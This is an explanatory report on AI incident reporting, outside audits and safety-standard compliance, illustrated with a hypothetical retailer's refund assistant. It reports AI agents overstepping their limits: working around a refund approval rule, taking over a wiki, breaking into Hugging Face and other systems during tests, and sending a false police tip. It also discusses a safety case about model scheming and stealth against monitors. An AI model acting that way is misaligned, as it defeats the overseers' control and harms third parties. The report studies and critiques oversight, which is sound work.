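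In this document, a control incident is an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set to define its task or keep people in charge. It counts whether or not anyone outside is affected. A near miss is an event that fell short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The agencies contrast a control incident, where the AI system is the source, with a cybersecurity incident, where a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, for instance when an agent breaks into another company's server on its own initiative.

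If an attacker tricks an agent into doing something, the agencies treat the action as instructed and don't count it as a control incident. Suppose the retailer's assistant splits a €200 refund into four payments to get around the €50 approval limit. If the assistant did this unprompted, it could be a control incident, provided the action was significant. If a customer's hidden instructions caused it, it is fraud or a cybersecurity incident. The loss is €200 either way, but the repair differs. In the first case the retailer has to find out why the assistant worked around a rule, and in the second, how the instructions got in.

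The definition leaves out most everyday harm from AI products. An outsider gave the instructions in the Instagram break-ins, and the Drift theft used stolen access tokens, so neither fits. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer false information but probably didn't overstep any limit on its task. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security executive objects on similar grounds that the practices address the laboratories and not the organisations their agents have affected. His company sells security services, but the definition's wording supports his point about prompt injection. The limit is reasonable for a document about agents that depart from their instructions, but the definition would be a poor basis for counting the harm that AI systems do.

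NIST may fill part of the gap. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency plans to revise its general incident-response guide, with one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. The second part could cover a chatbot's false promise.

The October practices also cover reporting. National Law Review summarises them as telling the affected parties, meeting every legal duty to report, and voluntarily sharing further details of incidents and near misses with the government. Near misses are worth collecting because they are more common than disasters and show which final safeguard prevented harm. They are also easier to leave unreported, since no victim will ask about them.

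### Duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, as adopted, requires the provider of a high-risk system to carry out "post-market monitoring", which means collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life under a written plan. Providers must also report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. Providers must generally report within 15 days of learning of an incident, but the limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure.

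Sources differ on when these duties begin. The European Union has postponed its rules on high-risk systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. But Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in an online tracker of legislation, lists the monitoring and incident-reporting duties as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in products such as toys and medical devices.

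According to the tracker, the proposed delay covered only the first three sections of one chapter, and the monitoring duties are in another. However, the first of those sections contains the rules that make a system high-risk, so a provider could argue that the monitoring duties cover no systems until those rules apply. A cautious maker of medical devices would start monitoring now, since the regulator may decide that the duties were not delayed.

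Since 2 August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those that the Act treats as posing systemic risk, have had to track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission's power to enforce the Act dates from 2 August 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU sets timeline for AI transparency rules as deepfake scrutiny escalates*). These duties apply to the retailer's AI supplier if its model is capable enough, but not to the retailer.

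Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which sets deadlines for a first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The code also asks signatories to monitor their models after release, and suggests gathering information through user feedback and rewards for reporting flaws. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that a provider must assign within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. Separating these responsibilities makes it less likely that only the people who want to release a model will judge its incident record.

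The first cases have exposed uncertainty about incident severity and about tests before release. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about agents that took over a German-language wiki for programmers in the spring. The confirmation came only days after Reuters made the episode public. Researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by the agents, according to Benin Web TV's *L'UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné*. In the RubyGems case, the Commission knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report. The Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before the duty to report applies, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

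The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during such a test in July. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that legal experts doubt the Act covers such cases, while a Commission official argues that it can when a model escapes its test and affects the EU market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this incident was reportable but future ones may not be. The official's view fits the purpose of the rule better, since a hacked company suffers the same damage whether or not the model has been released. But firms can't base their plans on one official's view, and the Commission could settle the question by publishing guidance.

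In addition to the companies' reports, the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred, where the EU was affected, and what the companies have changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets separate rules for digital security. Since 11 September 2026, makers of products with digital elements have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. A fuller notice must follow within 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). These deadlines are much shorter than the AI Act's 15 days, which makes sense where other users of the product may also be under attack. California's SB 53 has its own reporting rules, so one event at a large AI company can trigger several reporting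 deadlines.

### When a low count is good news

Companies often cite a low number of reported incidents as evidence that a system is safe. When many people use the system, a low count is real evidence that it rarely causes obvious, costly harms such as emptied bank accounts. It is much weaker evidence about harms that are easy to miss, such as a wrongly denied refund.

Suppose the retailer's assistant wrongly denies a refund in 100 conversations a month. One customer in ten realises that the answer was wrong, three in ten of those complain, and staff trace half of the complaints to the assistant. Each harmful conversation has a 1.5% chance of becoming a recorded incident. The retailer will record an average of 1.5 incidents a month, and none in about 22% of months.

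Under these conditions, the retailer can conclude very little from a month with no recorded incidents. Even with 198 harmful conversations, there would be a 5% chance of recording none. If the retailer caught 90% of such conversations, a month with no records would mean that probably no more than one had occurred. To measure its own detection rate, the retailer can plant known errors in copies of real chats and count how many its reviewers and classifiers catch. This does not measure whether customers notice errors and complain. To learn that, the retailer would have to phone a sample of people whose refunds the assistant refused.

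The number of incidents a company finds can depend on how it searches for them. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its past evaluation runs and found three in which its models had got into other organisations' systems. These were tests before release, but the intrusions had gone uncounted until the review. By his own count, the executive writing in TechRadar puts the number of unauthorised actions by AI agents at four laboratories at over 80, compared with about 30 that the laboratories disclosed between July and October 2026. He doesn't set out a method that others could repeat. He also notes that Anthropic took 72 days to detect a false tip that one of its models had sent to the police in Philadelphia, so a count for any recent month is likely to rise later.

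Comparing firms by their incident counts can therefore reward a firm for detecting less harm. If the retailer adds a button for reporting a bad answer and trains its staff to recognise the assistant's errors, the share of harmful conversations that it records might rise from 1.5% to 9%. Its monthly count would then rise from 1.5 to nine, even though customers suffered the same harm. A manager whose bonus depended on a low count would have a reason to leave the button out. It would be much harder for firms to appear safe by missing incidents if they published the number of conversations, their detection methods and the estimated share of harm those methods catch alongside the count.

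## Who checks: developers, governments and independent auditors

A low incident count or a good test score reassures customers only if they trust whoever produced it. Three parties could check the furniture retailer's assistant: the AI company that supplies the model, the retailer, and an auditor independent of both.

The AI company knows the model best. It can test unreleased versions, turn filters on and off, and fix the faults it finds, but it loses sales when the results are bad. The retailer tests the assistant its customers use. Improper refunds cost it money, so it has good reason to look for them, but it has much less reason to look for refunds the assistant wrongly denied, which save it money.

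Independent auditors don't share the interests of developers or governments, but they usually have the least time and see only what those two provide. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind one of the state's two new laws on AI auditors, argued that the public can't expect industry to "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The laws don't require any audits, despite the headline.

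### Auditing a design and auditing a period

An auditor can examine whether a safeguard is well designed, or whether it worked throughout a period. Accountants separate the two in SOC 2 reports, which software suppliers often show to business customers. A Type 1 report covers the design of a firm's controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated as intended over a period of months, often a full year.

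Suppose the retailer's rule is that an employee must approve any refund above €50. To audit the design, the auditor reads the rule, inspects the code, requests a €60 refund and checks that the payment waits for approval. To audit how the rule worked over the year, the auditor looks for an approval for each refund above €50 that the shop paid. If staff switched the rule off for ten days during the Christmas rush, a design audit in March would find nothing wrong.

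An audit that covers a period can also miss such a gap if it relies on a sample. An auditor who checks 25 random days of the year has only about an even chance of including one of the ten bad days, and would have to check 94 days for a 95% chance. Refunds do not need sampling, because software can match every payment to its approval. Sampling matters more for safeguards that depend on judgement, such as having staff deal with chats that a classifier flags.

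The same distinction was central to an external review of a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. It reasoned that to do so, a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and awareness of its own situation, and its tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked both.

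For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) had six people review the safety case for about one day a week over three months. They judged the stealth tests to be moderate evidence that the model did badly on those tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the ability in real use. They also doubted that severe harm takes much stealth. In 2012, ordinary controls failed at the trading firm Knight Capital without anyone hiding anything, and a faulty software release sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

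The review's most general objection is that test scores describe a model at one moment. Barrett and colleagues point out that the aviation, nuclear power and medical device industries never rely on product tests alone, and also require evidence about the processes and organisation behind the product. A score on a stealth test does not show whether the company will still have people reading the monitoring alerts next year. The reviewers also warn that staff may come to rely too heavily on AI and let their checks weaken, leaving a gap that a later model exploits.

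The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, which helps counter a developer's bias towards its own argument but makes their reading one-sided. They also say that the gaps reflect the state of the field rather than a fault specific to DeepMind. Their objection still applies to any safety argument based only on tests. The missing evidence would have to come from an audit that checked over a period of time, for example, whether the monitors ran and whether staff answered the alerts. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers some of this but involves no test of the model.

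### What access lets an outsider conclude

Barrett and colleagues had little contact with DeepMind and worked almost entirely from published documents. From these they could find holes in the argument, but not establish basic facts about its use. They couldn't tell whether the safety case had influenced the decision to release the model, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Other kinds of access support other conclusions:

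| What the outsider gets | What it can show | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Whether the developer's argument holds together | Whether the facts in it are true |
| The product as customers use it | That a safeguard fails, if the outsider beats it | Which layer stopped the attacks that failed |
| The model with safeguards reduced or removed | What the model could help an attacker do if the safeguards failed | How well the safeguards hold |
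| Internal data and logs | Past failures, trends, and the abilities of unreleased models | Whether the records are complete and correct |
| Private interviews with staff | Whether people follow the written rules | Anything that staff don't know or won't say |

An outside evaluator needs access to a model both with and without its safeguards to measure how much they contribute. Suppose a model gives dangerous help on two out of 100 requests with its safeguards on. If it would help with 90 without them, the safeguards stop about 98% of the dangerous responses. If it would help with only five, the safeguards stop 60%, and the model appears safe mostly because it lacks the knowledge to help. The developer's next model will probably know more, so the risk in the second case is much greater than the score suggests.

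It also matters which version of a model is tested. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became the nonprofit METR, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the center's caveat that a reliable judgement would require experiments on the final version, including fine-tuning by the evaluators. Fine-tuning is further training, which can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't.

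Access to a developer's records lets an outsider examine what happened over a period, which testing in a single week can't do. But the outsider has to trust the developer that the records are complete, unless it can compare them with something the developer doesn't control, such as bills from a computing supplier or reports from customers.

### The US government's voluntary agreements

The most extensive outside testing in the United States takes place under agreements between AI developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had been working with CAISI since 2024 and have renegotiated their terms, so all the leading American developers now take part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

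By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. It tests models both before and after release. Developers often provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers can see what the models can do. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some of the testing can happen in classified settings. A private auditor could hardly match this for weapons risks, because judging whether a model's answer about a pathogen is dangerous may require classified knowledge.

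The public learns little from CAISI's tests. Running 40 of them took effort, but CAISI has published few of its methods, so outsiders can't judge how demanding most of the tests were. The announcement mentions "voluntary product improvements" but no result that would stop a release. Some secrecy is justified, since a test of weapons knowledge can also teach that knowledge. CAISI has less reason to withhold which models it tested, what kinds of risk it covered and whether the developer fixed the problems it found.

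Since then the centre has become less open. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. In August, Congress had begun asking why. The centre had no permanent head, and its annual budget of $10 million was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

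Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings to please the industry. Others quoted in the story think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but the public can't tell which is happening if an outside evaluator doesn't publish its findings. The White House's record on openness is not encouraging. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August and had still not released it on 10 September.

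The agreements are also fragile, because developers joined voluntarily and Congress has not given the centre permanent legal standing. Staffing is another difficulty, because many of the people who know how to test advanced models learned it at the companies that make them. Collin Burns, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, lasted four days as director in spring 2026. He had given up his Anthropic shares to take the job, but White House officials were concerned about his ties to the company, with which the administration was in dispute.

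### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR is a Berkeley nonprofit funded by donations. It takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it access and free use of their models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave it much deeper access than product testers normally get, sharing benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics and letting it interview researchers. METR wanted to know how fast the company's models were improving and how much of that speed came from AI doing research work. Faster progress leaves less time to test each model and repair its safeguards.

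METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gives a main estimate that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Staff using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. People's impressions of their own work are a poor guide to the speed of a whole company, and the benchmark records gave METR firmer evidence to compare with them.

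METR also compared the public and private versions of one document, which required inside access. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. Using numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was literally true, but it would have led readers to think the company was comfortably below its mark of two.

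METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

METR based its assessment on records and interviews and, according to Brinsa, neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Anthropic could also decline individual requests. The findings therefore depend on Anthropic's data, which METR had few ways to check for errors.

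The other limit is the redactions, which removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could speed up other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that the company had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing but can't retrace the reasoning. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted in a statement that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the company had probably got the trade-off right (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). His argument has some force here, because explaining what makes AI research faster would help other developers speed up, but it would not justify redacting a finding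 about a weak safeguard.

METR's earlier reviews suggest that an invited evaluator can still be critical. In May, METR (2026) published its view that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It objected, for instance, to a staff survey with a small sample and loosely framed questions. We can't tell from this whether METR held anything back, and one evaluator's conduct isn't enough to judge the whole profession.

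### How much control the company keeps

In October Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access like that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that it wants to be accountable to the public but can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets evaluators see the material and share their reasoned conclusions. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. This arrangement is separate from the 11-week assessment.

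Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. The company can still redact their work, but they can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing its content. METR, in the top tier, has similar publication rights and much wider access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report.

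The approval rule in the lowest tier makes a favourable review less informative. If a company can block publication, readers see the good reviews and perhaps some of the bad ones, and can't estimate how many were withheld. Requiring the company to announce every review when it begins would help, because readers could then notice a missing result. METR proposed steps in this direction the day before Anthropic's announcement, calling for private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about limits on access.

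Reuters had also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets, though a source said Anthropic had since become more flexible. The companies still choose their reviewers, which can bias results even if every reviewer is honest and unpaid. For example, five competent auditors using somewhat different methods might put the success rate of attacks on the retailer's assistant at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7%. If the retailer knows their methods and hires the first auditor, the published figure is 3%, while the average of the five is 5%.

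### California's register of auditors

California has begun to regulate auditors rather than require audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026, and on 18 September he issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some of their deadlines forward by about a year.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from offering or conducting a "covered AI audit" in California unless they are on a register, according to Mondaq. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a firm needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not take on work where a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone who held material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited firm in the previous 12 months. Each report must include the audit's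 scope, results and limitations, the measures to fix any deficiencies, and whether the firm followed its own internal safety standards. A confirmed violation can lead to removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General.

SB 813 adds a voluntary tier above this one, made up of independent verification organisations. To qualify, an auditor must show the state that it has expertise in assessing AI risks. Once designated, it must report every year on its methods and on funding sources that could affect its independence.

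Under the order, the state has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for these organisations. Mondaq gives two deadlines for opening the register, 1 May and 1 December 2027. Recommendations on stronger measures were due by 16 November 2026 and were to cover placing verifiers inside AI companies, having them check the companies' published safety frameworks and risk assessments, and a government-verified "kill switch".

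SB 813 gives developers a reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from a model, the company's having had an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat it as a mitigating factor. The provision could also reward lenient audits unless courts look closely at what the auditor did.

The definition of a covered audit is also a problem, because an auditor who checks compliance with SB 53 will be checking a company against a framework the company wrote itself. Under AB 1405, registered auditors are also expected to follow procedures that refer to ISO and NIST standards, most of which have no pass marks.

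Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a broader version of this objection. She thinks outside groups have a valuable role, but that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature for the danger of losing control of AI, because there are no settled methods for measuring it and companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could falsify. She would first make the evidence public so that standards can develop. This is a good argument about loss of control, but it applies much less to the retailer's refund limit, where the claim is precise and a second tester can check it.

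### The case for and against outside audits

OpenAI and Anthropic are among the supporters of outside checks. Anthropic argues for them on grounds of accountability, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the government's testing centre more money and backing. Supporters can also point out that a customer like the retailer has no means of testing a supplier's claims about biological weapons or stolen model weights, and that one thorough audit is cheaper than having every customer try. The companies also have their own interests in outside checks, since a report can help them win customers and is less restrictive than a licence or a ban.

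The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objects that state rules on AI audits will fragment the market by making developers meet different requirements in each state. State rules already differ. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires major developers of advanced models to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), while California's laws leave the audit voluntary and regulate who may perform it. Different rules cost small auditors and developers proportionally more. SB 813 partly addresses this by requiring the state to accept earlier audits made for similar purposes, such as SOC 2 reports, once a comparison has identified what they leave out. A federal standard would address it better, but none exists, and waiting for one would leave developers' own word as the only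 evidence.

### Do auditors go easy on the firms that pay them?

The more serious worry about commercial audits is that a firm can replace an auditor who finds too many problems. The best evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Each year, plants there with a high potential to pollute had to choose and pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator.

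*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial on 473 plants. The researchers changed the auditors' incentives at 233 plants chosen at random. These plants no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central pool. A separate team repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year auditors also earned more for accurate readings. The other 240 plants kept the old system.

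Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Even if every reported violation was real, the auditors had passed 52 of every 59 violating plants, or 88%. Many of their readings were just under the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report a violating plant as compliant. The plants they audited responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

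The Gujarat trial shows that paid auditors can fail on a large scale, and that the fault lay largely in how the system selected, paid and checked them. The same incentives exist in AI, where developers choose their reviewers and commercial auditors depend on repeat business. California's independence rules cover shareholdings, past jobs and self-review, but they appear to allow ordinary audit fees, since banning them would leave few commercial auditors in business. Registered auditors in California would therefore be paid in much the same way as auditors under Gujarat's old system.

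But AI lacks several things that made the reform work. The regulator in Gujarat could penalise a plant, so honest readings led to less pollution. Audits there were also compulsory. If California randomly assigned strict auditors to developers who had volunteered for audits, those developers could stop volunteering. Illinois requires annual audits of major developers, so it is better placed to try random assignment.

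The repeat measurements were possible because there was a number to measure again. A second team can repeat the retailer's refund test by running another 59 simulated attackers against the stored version and checking whether the two results agree within chance. It can't easily repeat an auditor's judgement that a company's risk management is adequate. The trial also made all its changes at once, so its results don't separate the effects of random assignment, the fee, the repeat checks and the bonus. Gujarat has hundreds of factories, but there are only a few leading AI developers and not many people able to audit them, so random assignment would often produce the same auditor that the company would have picked.

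The repeat checks are the part AI regulators could copy most easily. They need no new market for auditors, only a budget, the right to re-examine a random sample of audits, and an obligation on developers to keep the tested version available. Where a standard has a pass mark, as China's does, a regulator can also look for the kind of clustering that exposed the Gujarat auditors. Scores clustered just above 90% could mean that testers were lenient or that developers stopped improving once they had passed, and only a second measurement would show which.

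## Where practice falls short of the standards

Few people repeat an AI company's measurements the way researchers repeated the auditors' readings in Gujarat, so most of the evidence on whether companies meet their standards comes from the companies' own publications and a few incidents that became public.

A standard can fail customers for different reasons, as shown by the furniture retailer's rule that an employee must approve any refund above €50. If staff switch the rule off during the Christmas rush, the failure is one of adherence, because the shop isn't following its standard. If the rule is on but a customer persuades the assistant to pay €200 in four parts, the failure is one of effectiveness, because the safeguard doesn't stop the harm. If the assistant promises a discount that the shop never offered, the failure is one of coverage, because the rule works but doesn't apply to promises.

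Each failure needs its own remedy. Inspections and fines can make a firm follow a rule, but they don't improve a rule that doesn't work, and inspectors can't check a firm against a requirement that no one has written.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments on subjects such as adversarial testing, the protection of model weights and public reporting. Apple signed in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked how far the 16 companies had kept these commitments. The study split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored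 every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average company earned 53% of the points. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results, but only 17% fits the detailed scores. No company met all three of the commitment's indicators, so even if the other five companies had each met two, the average would be only 20.8%.

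Some of the high scores are weak evidence of good practice. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them make no models that generate either and mostly received the points automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta's partnerships with child-protection organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

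The vague wording of the commitments caused much of the scorers' disagreement. The companies committed to "advancing privacy", for instance, without saying what would count as an advance, so the researchers had to decide. Another team might have arrived at 45% or 60% from the same documents. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company has reached it.

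### Promises in companies' own frameworks

The safety frameworks companies write for themselves are more detailed, and nonprofit groups have begun to grade them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scores 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it divides responsibility for them. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% for exemplary treatment. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

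Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. A company that copied the best of the 12 companies' provisions on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Companies could therefore make up much of the shortfall without solving open scientific problems, because at least one competitor has already written something better.

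These scores measure how much companies promise, so a company that promised very little and kept every promise would still score badly. The study gives one example of a broken promise. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. A draft of the framework had also set specific limits on hacking ability, which Grok 4 exceeded. The final version, published a month after the model, omitted those limits.

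SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%, so it is not a fully independent judge. The study discloses this and publishes the reasons for every score, which lets readers check whether SaferAI scored G42 generously.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic received the best grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models approached dangerous thresholds.

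The institute campaigns for strict action on catastrophic AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of its reviewers share that concern. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights, because their customers add the safety controls themselves. That is a fair objection to comparing Mistral's safeguards with those of closed-model companies, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had published no safety framework, which a company can write whether or not it releases weights.

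The three ratings put the same companies near the top but give very different impressions of how well they are doing:

| Company | Promises to the White House, to end of 2024 | Content of safety framework, 2025 | Overall grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | not graded |
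| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | not graded |

OpenAI's scores of 83% from Wang and colleagues and 33% from SaferAI measure different things, so they don't show that its conduct got worse. Wang and colleagues assessed whether the company had done at least something towards each of a set of modest promises, while SaferAI compared its written policy with an ideal from much older industries. Quoting either score without explaining what it measures is misleading.

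### Changing the promise

A company can also stay in full compliance with its standard by rewriting it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of the 12 companies' frameworks that could still be found, along with the companies' own accounts of each revision. Zhu then traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of successive versions and checked whether someone reading only the company's account would learn of each material change.

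Companies failed to identify 64% of the changes that Zhu traced. The figure falls to 30% if a company gets credit for naming the subject of a change without saying what changed. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies failed to identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

Although the method was careful, these figures have weaknesses. An AI system did the first round of coding, and no second person coded the changes independently. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it had become stricter in one respect and looser in another, which raises the share of weakenings. Even so, the finding exposes a gap in SB 53. A company that changes its framework must publish a justification, but the justification doesn't have to list the changes. A reader can therefore learn why a company revised its policy without learning which commitments it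 dropped.

Anthropic has shown that the remedy is easy. With each revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2, it has published a marked-up copy showing every change. Zhu checked one of these revisions in full and found five material changes, all visible in the marked-up copy. Anthropic's shorter summaries omitted or only partly described two of them.

### Does a public document show practice or only disclosure?

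Scores based on public documents can be too high or too low. Suppose that 60 of 100 retailers review their assistants' logs every week, but only half of those 60 mention it on their websites. Another ten claim to do it but don't. A researcher who scored the websites would credit 40 retailers, missing 30 that do the reviews and including 10 that don't.

How much a lack of public evidence distorts a score depends on the practice. Companies have good reasons to keep their defences for model weights private, so an average of 17% on that commitment is weak evidence of poor security. They could still disclose more, since at least one company met each of the three indicators. A reward scheme for reporting flaws, by contrast, works only if people outside the company know about it, so a lack of public evidence is good evidence that the scheme was missing. The 16 companies averaged 34% on the commitment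 to such schemes, and half scored zero.

Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised the White House that they would publish proof of what they had done. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for public evidence that most of the commitments didn't require, though they argue that firms which make public promises should expect the public to check them. The Future of Life Institute based its grades on documents, models' scores on safety benchmarks, and survey answers from five of the nine companies, but it acknowledges that it had to assume the companies' statements were true.

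These ratings are therefore good evidence of how little outsiders can establish, but weaker evidence of what companies do. Ratings of documents can't replace direct checks of adherence, such as an auditor matching the retailer's payments to its approvals.

### Does meeting a standard reduce harm?

Skilled attackers get past most AI safeguards if they have enough time, so a firm can follow a standard fully and still have weak protection. It is therefore unclear whether meeting a standard reduces the harm a firm suffers. The AI standards are too new for anyone to answer this directly. Firms have been certified against ordinary computer security standards for much longer, but the question is hard to answer there too, even with years of data.

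The British government launched the Cyber Essentials certificate in 2014. To get it, an organisation needs five kinds of safeguard: firewalls, secure settings, prompt security updates, limits on what each user account can do, and protection against malicious software. For the basic certificate, the organisation assesses itself and an outside body reviews the answers. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds hands-on testing.

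The government promotes the scheme by saying that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. The certificate may account for only part of that difference, because careful firms are more likely to get certified and would probably suffer fewer incidents anyway.

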